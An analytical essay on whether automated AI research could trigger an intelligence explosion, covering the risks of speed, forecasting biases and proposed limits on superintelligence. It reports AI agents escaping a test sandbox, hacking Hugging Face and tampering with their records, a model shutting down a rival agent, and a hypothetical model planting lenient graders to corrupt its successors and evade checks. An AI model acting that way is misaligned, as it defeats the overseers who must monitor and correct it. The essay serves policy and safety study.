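So far, AI has had a modest effect on most companies. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau data in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026), and the latest increase was 0.4 percentage points. The Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 to cover more uses of AI, so figures from before then aren't comparable.

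In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, about 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Over the same period, the share of organisations rolling AI out widely rose from 38% to 44%. For most of the 37%, AI contributed less than 5% of profit, according to Clubic's *L'investissement IA grimpe, l'impact sur les profits fait du surplace, selon McKinsey* (2026).

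This is roughly what Kapoor and colleagues would predict. If an employee writes a report in half the time but it then waits a week for approval, the company gains very little. About 6% of respondents said AI had a significant effect and accounted for at least 5% of profit. Their organisations were more likely to have redesigned their work around AI, but well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and profiting from AI, so this doesn't prove that the redesign caused the profits. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells advice on reorganising companies.

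But profit is a poor measure of how much a technology matters. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs by 10%, competition may force them all to lower their prices, so customers get the benefit. Counting businesses is also flawed, because it gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. Use is far higher where the work is mostly digital. Clubic reports that 18% of French companies used AI in 2025, compared with 59% of those in information and communication.

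The figures are also for AI that people have to choose, buy and fit into their work. *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* argues that general AI would be less like a tool and more like a new intelligent species, able to look for jobs and start companies by itself. A drug company run by such machines would still have to wait for clinical trials, but it wouldn't have to persuade its staff to change how they work.

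## Why would a sudden rise in intelligence be dangerous?

Large effects are welcome when machines do what people want, but nobody knows how to guarantee that they will. Chan and colleagues report that current AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Most of these failures have been minor so far. People usually notice them, the systems can't do enormous damage in the meantime, and developers can retrain a model before they build a much stronger one. If far more capable systems arrived suddenly and in large numbers, they could do more damage, and people would have less chance to notice or correct their failures.

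Chan and colleagues estimate that if future AI systems matched human experts at similar running costs, OpenAI could get 20 million working days of research every day, give or take a factor of ten. The company can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens a day, and AI models use about 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person a working day. If 5,000 employees each checked ten of those working days daily, they would see 1/400 of the research. Other AI systems would have to check the rest, and copies of the same model are likely to miss the same errors.

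### Four dangers of speed

Ord gives four reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. One is that it would probably speed up AI's abilities more than safety research, decisions inside the company or society's response. Suppose that at today's pace a dangerous ability is three years away and a reliable safeguard against it is two years away. If AI makes capability research ten times faster but safety research only three times faster, the ability arrives in 3.6 months and the safeguard in eight months.

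Safety work could easily fall behind if intelligence rose suddenly. A machine can quickly measure whether a change has lowered a model's loss, but it is much harder to tell whether a model behaves well because it has the right goals or because it has noticed that it is being tested. Many safeguards also depend on the physical world. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person, while a virus spreads by itself. They think defenders have a better chance of keeping up in cybersecurity, where most of the work on both sides is digital.

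Ord's next reason is that a single misaligned system could corrupt all of its successors. For example, a company might have its current model do most of the work on the next one. Suppose training has left the current model aiming to pass automated checks, whether or not its work is sound. It could write thousands of practice tasks for its successor, along with grading programs, some of which give full marks to answers that only look right. Engineers who read one task in 400 might find nothing odd. The successor would learn the same aim more thoroughly, hide its shortcuts better, and write the tasks and safety tests for the model after that.

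At today's pace, customers would probably complain about a faulty model's work before the company had built many more models. If a new model appeared every few weeks and the company used each one internally first, the fault could pass through several generations before anyone outside saw it. The company would then rely on faulty models to find the fault. The surest way for a model to pass every check is to control whoever does the checking, and a superintelligent model might be able to do this even though a weak one can't.

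Ord has deliberate corruption in mind, but a model could also pass on a fault by accident. A model that tried to corrupt its successor would have to give it particular goals, which people can't yet do reliably. An accidental fault could arise without that skill. Small risks also add up when the damage is permanent. If each generation had a 2% chance of acquiring a fault that all later ones inherited, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 generations would be about 33%.

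Ord also expects each release to make a larger jump. If effective training compute grows tenfold a year and a company releases a model every three months, each model has about 1.8 times as much as the last. If progress became ten times as fast and the release schedule stayed the same, each would have about 316 times as much. Society would lose the chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful systems.

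A recent failure shows how valuable that chance is. OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. People found out, investigated and published reports. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic, which had incidents of its own, has since made its test environments more secure and paused many tests that give models internet access. After a 316-fold jump, people might be unable to stop even the first model that broke out.

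The last of the four dangers is that a small lead could become decisive. If progress were ten times as fast, a company three months behind its rival would be two and a half years behind by today's standards. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. A country that expected its rival to gain such a lead might attack first. This danger doesn't require misalignment, because a perfectly obedient system would also give its owner the advantage. The lead might not last, though, if rivals copied the methods or stole the model.

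### Why old test results may not carry over

Without a theory that predicts how a model will behave, developers have to rely on tests. If a model completes 1,000 test tasks without misbehaving, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on less than about 0.3% of such tasks, which still allows nearly 3,000 failures in a million. That conclusion holds only for the same model on the same sort of task.

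A stronger model breaks both conditions. A model that can't find a way out of its test environment will pass an escape test even if it would leave given the chance, so its result can't be used to predict what a successor that can get out will do. The successor may also recognise that it is being tested. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them, and current methods of checking their alignment to work less well. He also expects new abilities that OpenAI can't name in advance and may not be testing for.

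If a fault persists through many small increases in intelligence, researchers can study it in a weak model and watch how it changes. Larger jumps make it less reliable to predict a stronger model's behavior from these earlier tests.

### The joint paper of September 2026

Chan and colleagues' paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

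The paper argues that AI systems will automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and that this could set off an intelligence explosion. In 2023, AI could complete only research tasks that take an expert seconds. The best systems can now complete some that take hours or days, and if the recent trend continues, they will handle projects lasting several months by mid-2028. One automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

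Chan and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their evidence. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish. After 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress, though models can generate their own training data where answers are easy to check. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else. They also say that AI's productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed to start an intelligence explosion.

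Its proposals come under three headings.

- Visibility. Companies could have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide spending between people and computing, and any incidents involving internal systems. Outside experts could test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.
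- Control. Governments could require safety measures before a company expands its automated research, limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and prepare to pause particular work in a data centre. Countries could also develop ways to verify one another's compliance, and run war games to reduce the risk of conflict.
- Preparation. Governments could write emergency plans, fund medical defences and make sure that their own use of AI stays within the law.

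The case for visibility is the strongest, because the reports would be useful even if no intelligence explosion came. They would supply the data that researchers need to estimate whether one is possible. Ord suggests that companies should also report their generation times. Controls are riskier, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed ones to slow down every company except its favourite.

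The paper has numbers to support rapid progress, but its evidence that rapid progress would end in disaster is weaker, consisting mostly of arguments and a few incidents. Stronger evidence is hard to get for a danger that nobody has yet experienced, and the paper's proposals depend only on the danger being plausible.

### How high is the risk now?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one controlled experiment, where several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competitor.

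METR reviewed the report in October. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it questioned Anthropic's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

The risk from AI can be low because the safeguards work or because the models can't yet do much damage. The second reason won't hold for long if models keep improving quickly, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's verdict is evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but it will become less reassuring with each more capable model unless the safeguards improve too.

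Anthropic's reports have had a related gap. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked a large acceleration of research before full automation. If a company doesn't worry about speed until AI does all the research, it could miss much of the speed-up.

### Goals, time and resources

A very intelligent system with no harmful goals and no means of acting on the world wouldn't be dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that human extinction doesn't follow directly from advanced intelligence. For a machine acting on its own, they also consider how autonomous it is, what other systems it can access, whether it can keep running and how weak its safeguards are. Extinction would require further steps, because people live in many different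 places and some could adapt even to a terrible disaster.

This is right, but companies have strong commercial reasons to provide autonomy and access, especially in AI research, where a system that can't edit code or run experiments is of little use. A system also doesn't need hostile goals to be dangerous. It can complete almost any long task more reliably if it keeps running and has more resources. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this possibility but deny that every capable AI must seek power. The agents that hacked Hugging Face had no known hostility toward the company, but they gained access that nobody had given them while trying to complete a test.

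Another objection is that gradual progress would leave time to adapt. Chan and colleagues grant that AI may become superhuman in subjects such as mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give society more time. The response to the recent hacking incidents is also encouraging, because developers learned from them and changed their practices before much stronger models arrived.

This objection is a good one if the change takes decades and people use the time to prepare. But growth can be smooth and still too fast for a legislature, as it might be in an explosion that passes through Ord's phases. If a law takes two years to pass and AI makes ten years of progress in that time, the law will be out of date when it takes effect. Slow change can also be dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could hand over one decision after another, with no single disaster to warn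 them, until they had no realistic way to take back control.

Control of resources may matter more than intelligence. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites the Manhattan Project as an example. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the cost, while 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, later told Congress that scientists alone could not have produced a bomb.

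Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a mathematical version of this case. An agent has to choose which idea to test next, and a fraction r of the available ideas are productive. With probability β it picks the best one, and otherwise it guesses, so its chance of picking a productive idea is

β + (1 − β)r

When one idea in a hundred is productive, a strong agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 90.1% of the time and a weak one with β = 0.1 succeeds 10.9% of the time, so the strong agent makes progress about 8.3 times as fast. Its advantage can't exceed nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however rare good ideas become. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose perfectly took about 95 times as long to finish when each test took 100 times as long. Requiring permission at ten points cut the strong agent's advantage in digital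 work from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that governments should restrict what AI systems can do and know, instead of concentrating on how intelligent they are.

The limit of nine follows from the numbers chosen for the two agents. If people picked the best idea only once in a thousand attempts, the limit would be 900. The model also assumes that intelligence cannot shorten a test. Luuk accepts that the protection is weakest in purely digital work, which includes most AI research.

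Restricting access is still a good idea, and Chan and colleagues recommend it for some automated research. But restrictions work only if the system can't evade them, and smarter systems will be better at evading them. Intelligence can also be used to obtain resources. In 1939 the physicists had no uranium plants, but Leo Szilard drafted a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that helped persuade President Roosevelt to take an interest in atomic bombs. So limits on access and limits on intelligence each make a failure of the other less dangerous.

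### A limit on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They argue that people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first limit, this would mainly mean showing that people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to it.

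The proposal directly addresses the danger of large jumps, but it leaves out most of the details needed to make a limit work. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei instead wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release.

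A limit also needs a measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. A model reads text it hasn't seen before and gives a probability p to each token that actually comes next. The loss, L, is the average of −ln p, and

perplexity = e^L

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, reports that the loss on the company's main test fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to less than 2.23.

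The change in loss looks small, but Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from lowering it. After OpenAI upgraded a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began answering mathematical questions that had been open for years. Tests of particular skills become useless once models master them, but loss remains a useful measure because a model can nearly always predict text a little better.

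Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December that developers can make a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. Perplexity measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and trains the model to write code, solve problems and act as an agent. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

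| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. thezvi similarly observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

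Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. A company might leave certain kinds of text out of training so that its model did worse on the test but no worse at its work. A limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to aim for high scores. Anthropic's larger recent models scored slightly better on its automated tests for misalignment, so pretraining may be the safer way to make models more capable. Kaplan cautioned that these results are harder to interpret because models are increasingly aware of being tested.

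Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki had already acknowledged, including that it misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but OpenAI didn't propose that. Pachocki also noted that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. As models approach it, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits on loss would allow larger and larger jumps.

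Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors inside the companies. He would also have companies wait before they use a new model to develop its successor. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model. If training takes three months, that would lengthen each round of improvement to five or six months. The wait would give people time to look for a fault before the next model inherited it. But a company that secretly skipped the wait would gain on its rivals, and Altman and Brockman say OpenAI already makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

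## Do people expect too little of greater intelligence?

Any limit on AI depends on a guess about what AI will do next. Many people who expect a singularity think these guesses are usually too low, because it is hard to imagine what a greater intelligence would do. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated what AI systems could do. But cautious forecasts of AI's effect on the economy have been right so far, and earlier generations of AI researchers often expected too much.

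### Why expectations might be too low

Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2007 post for MIRI that humans have been the smartest minds on the planet for the last hundred thousand years. Someone who tries to picture great intelligence will therefore picture a gifted person, perhaps a brilliant physics professor, and gifted people rarely change the world in a month.

People also expect change to continue at its past rate. Yudkowsky's post describes an intuition that the future will bring roughly as much change as we have seen in our lifetimes. If change is speeding up, that guess is too low.

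People may also expect too little because they have to use their own minds to imagine a superior one. A chess player who wonders what a stronger player would do can only consider moves he thinks of himself. Similarly, a list of things a superintelligence might invent contains only what its author could think of. A doctor in 1890 who listed the medical tools of the future would almost certainly have left out X-rays, which physicists discovered five years later.

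Knowing only human minds can also make people expect too much. Deep Blue played brilliant chess but wasn't clever at other things. It was natural to expect otherwise, because abilities tend to come together in people. Imagination can also set expectations too high, because a list of future inventions may include impossible ones. For example, many researchers expected a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 2, which may not exist. Expecting steady change, by contrast, always gives too low an estimate when growth is accelerating, and it is the easiest of these habits to test.

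### Experiments on exponential growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people estimate exponential growth. Teichman and Zamir (2022) describe an early experiment by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria in which 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it. Critics have since found serious flaws in its design, so later experiments are better evidence.

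*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes one with a simple design. A country has 974 cases of a disease, and participants guess how many it will have after 30 days. Some learn the daily growth rate, while others learn how long the number of cases takes to double. *Intuition and exponential growth* gives these results:

| What participants learned | Correct answer | Median guess | Share who showed the bias |
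|---|---|---|---|
| Cases grow 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Cases double every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Cases grow 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Cases double every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

At 26% a day, the first day adds 253 cases. Someone who wrongly added 253 cases every day would reach about 8,600 after 30 days. The median guess of 15,000 is much closer to this than to the correct answer, which is 67 times the guess. The participants who learned the doubling time did far better, though their median guess was still only about a quarter of the correct answer.

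Other ways of presenting the numbers help too. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each made predictions from 20 graphs of an epidemic. They underestimated most when the graph had a linear scale and the epidemic was well advanced. Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people made much smaller errors when they saw a falling quantity instead of a rising one. For example, population growth can be shown as a shrinking area of land per person.

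A warning can also reduce the error. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* tested this during the Covid pandemic by telling some Americans that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase. Their estimates of the previous week's cases then followed more of a curve.

AI forecasters make the same kind of mistake. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) admits that he had not fully understood what steady progress on a logarithmic scale means for test scores. If one advance doubles a model's score from 2% to 4%, an equal advance from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%.

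In the disease experiment, though, participants knew the growth rate, and the correct answer assumed that it would stay the same for 30 days. A real epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. The main dispute about an intelligence explosion is whether growth will continue and at what rate, which these experiments can't settle. They show only that people who accept a growth rate tend to underestimate how much growth it will produce.

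### Forecasts since 2022

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 forecasters. Some were experts on subjects such as AI or climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. By September 2025, the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that the two groups gave to four AI results that then happened:

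| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The four results weren't independent, because better language models improve on all these tests at once. It is therefore fairer to count the superforecasters' errors as one large mistake about the pace of AI than as four separate ones. Their figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening only if the results were independent.

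The same tournament is evidence against a general habit of expecting too little from technology. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, although superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A simple rule that extended existing trends did better than the individual forecasters across all the questions.

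Todd compared more recent AI forecasts with what happened. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. His forecast was more optimistic than most, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He explains that he wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

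Todd was even further off about unsolved problems. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027. AI solved one in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found experts less pessimistic. The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

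The newest published results from LEAP suggest that its members' forecasts still lag behind AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

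If artificial general intelligence comes this century, experts on the panel expect it in 2050 and superforecasters expect it in 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that outperforms a very good professional at almost every task in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' forecasting record is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but not a strong one, because a system can do very well on a mathematics test long before it can replace a good lawyer or manager.

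AI may also have caught up with superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters. Cowen was therefore close to right about this ability, although he expects AI to have only a small effect on economic growth.

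### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about how soon an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance, and Christiano 8%, that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, under suitable time limits, in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025.

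They bet credibility instead of money. Christiano measured it in bits, where one bit doubles how much weight an observer should give one forecaster compared with the other. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit

because he had given the event twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both of them had expected that outcome. His weight would then rise only 1.1-fold.

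In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won the bet. But he had also thought gold was unlikely. One commenter on the bet believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the probability above 16%, though superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put it much lower.

The result was also partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. Christiano had foreseen that some years would have enough easy problems for a machine to win gold without solving the hardest. He gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and the 2025 result didn't contradict that forecast. A year later the contest was no longer difficult for the leading models, and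 the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #178* that "Everyone aces the IMO".

The bet is good evidence that Christiano expected too little from AI in mathematics, but weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, because someone who expected steady, rapid progress could have predicted the medal as well as someone who expected a sudden jump.

### How soon would superintelligence follow?

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI. The median chance given for explosive technological progress in the same two years was 20%. Both answers can be reasonable, because a huge number of machines no smarter than people might still speed up research enormously.

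But the survey counts AI as human-level only when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks such as laundry. By that standard, superintelligence could arrive before human-level AI.

The date on which researchers expect machines to meet this standard has moved closer. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median from each survey, including the latest, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026:

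| Survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait fell by 27 years between the first survey and the last, which were eight years apart. If the original date had been a good estimate, the wait should have fallen by about eight years. Researchers seem to have been too pessimistic in 2016, though they could be too optimistic now, because nobody knows the real date yet. Expected dates have not always moved earlier. A poll by Sandberg and Bostrom from before 2016, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes, had a median of 2050, eleven years earlier than the 2016 figure, but the two polls questioned different groups of people.

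The wording of the question makes an even larger difference. In the 2024 survey, the median answer for when machines would be able to do every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded. Those at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find researchers.

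Cybernews conducted a smaller poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, but only 6% said that superintelligence does. So most of those who believe that machines have reached the human level don't think superintelligence has followed yet. About 26% said that AI can already improve itself recursively, and more than half thought that general intelligence needs a fundamental breakthrough. These figures are only a rough guide, because the sample is small and people understand the terms so differently.

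### Dates that passed

Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 1997. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but more than sixty years later they still can't.

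These men knew far more about computers than the general public, and they expected too much. Machines had gone from nothing to proving theorems in about a decade, so it was easy to think the hard part was over. Yudkowsky, who was sure other people expected too little, also expected machines to cross the human range much faster than they did.

More recent forecasts have failed too. In 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, but in March 2026 the best models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's simple games. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In June 2026, nine months after the six-month mark, Claude was writing only 80% of Anthropic's code.

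Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic over the last 18 months. What they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. That error is modest compared with the survey that put a solution to a Millennium-type problem 30 years away when it was less than two. Still, planning for a six-month wait that turns out to be 18 is a serious mistake if a company's budget depends on it.

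Enthusiasts can also be wrong about particular abilities. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the project's staff placed in the top tenth of 413 entrants in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025. But one made their least accurate forecast about a coding test, and the other two about a test of AI research, because they expected faster progress than occurred.

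### Why the bias doesn't support an extreme forecast

Knowing which way someone usually errs is useful only if you also have some idea of by how much. If your builder always underestimates how long a job will take and promises to finish the kitchen in two weeks, you might allow four weeks, but you wouldn't allow ten years.

The same is true of AI. Take three possibilities for the next few years, with made-up probabilities. Slow progress starts at 50%, fast but steady progress at 40% and an intelligence explosion at 10%. Results as surprising as those since 2022 have a 10% chance if progress is slow and an 80% chance in each of the other cases.

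| | Before the results | After the results |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 50% | 11% |
| Fast, steady progress | 40% | 71% |
| Intelligence explosion | 10% | 18% |

The surprising results make both an explosion and steady progress more likely, and slow progress less likely. Steady progress is still four times as likely as an explosion, as it was before the results. To change that ratio, you need evidence that would be more likely under one of these two scenarios than the other, such as a measurement of how much AI is speeding up its own development.

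METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast is evidence of this kind, and it has changed some forecasts considerably. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had hardly changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's best human researchers before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected this in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress, according to their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They may be right, but METR's range goes as low as 1.3 times, which would be a much weaker reason to bring the date forward.

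It is also somewhat unfair to use this bias to answer every objection. If a critic argues that the need for experiments will slow a superintelligence down, saying that people lack imagination doesn't address the argument. People who expect an intelligence explosion have the same kind of brain as the critic, so their imagination may be just as limited.

### Arrival and effect

Most of the surprises since 2022 have been about what AI can do, rather than how it has affected the world. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The effects that did exceed expectations were mostly in how much people use and pay for AI. Forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by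 the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

These errors are much smaller than the ones about mathematics, probably because companies change more slowly than models do. The green technology forecasts erred in the opposite direction, perhaps for a similar reason, since somebody has to finance and build a hydrogen plant however promising the technology looks in a laboratory.

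Forecasters who expect rapid progress in AI don't necessarily expect rapid economic growth. A 2026 study by Karger and colleagues, described in Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, gave economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Even in the fastest scenario, only people in the AI industry expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year. With moderate progress, the expected gain in growth was just 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

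These economic forecasts could still prove too low. They have been tested only while AI has been unable to do most jobs, and its effects might grow quickly once it can. LEAP's members have begun to expect larger effects. By spring 2026, experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as agriculture did, and an 11% chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans.

Nobody has yet shown that forecasters who are right about the next few years are also right about the longer term. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the questions it could score and the probability they gave to a catastrophe by 2100.
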